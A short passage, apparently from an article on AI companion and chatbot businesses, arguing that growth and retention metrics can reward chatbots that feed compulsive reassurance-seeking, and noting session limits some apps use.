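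Kim's three measures, growth, revenue retention and shipping speed, can all look excellent at a company that is hurting its customers. Common Sense Media gives the example of obsessive-compulsive disorder, which constant reassurance makes worse. Someone who asks a chatbot for reassurance forty times a day looks like a very loyal user. One of the safer school apps switches off its chat after 60 messages in three hours, and Slingshot says it designs Ash to discourage endless conversations. An investor who wants such limits has to accept lower usage figures at the next funding round.
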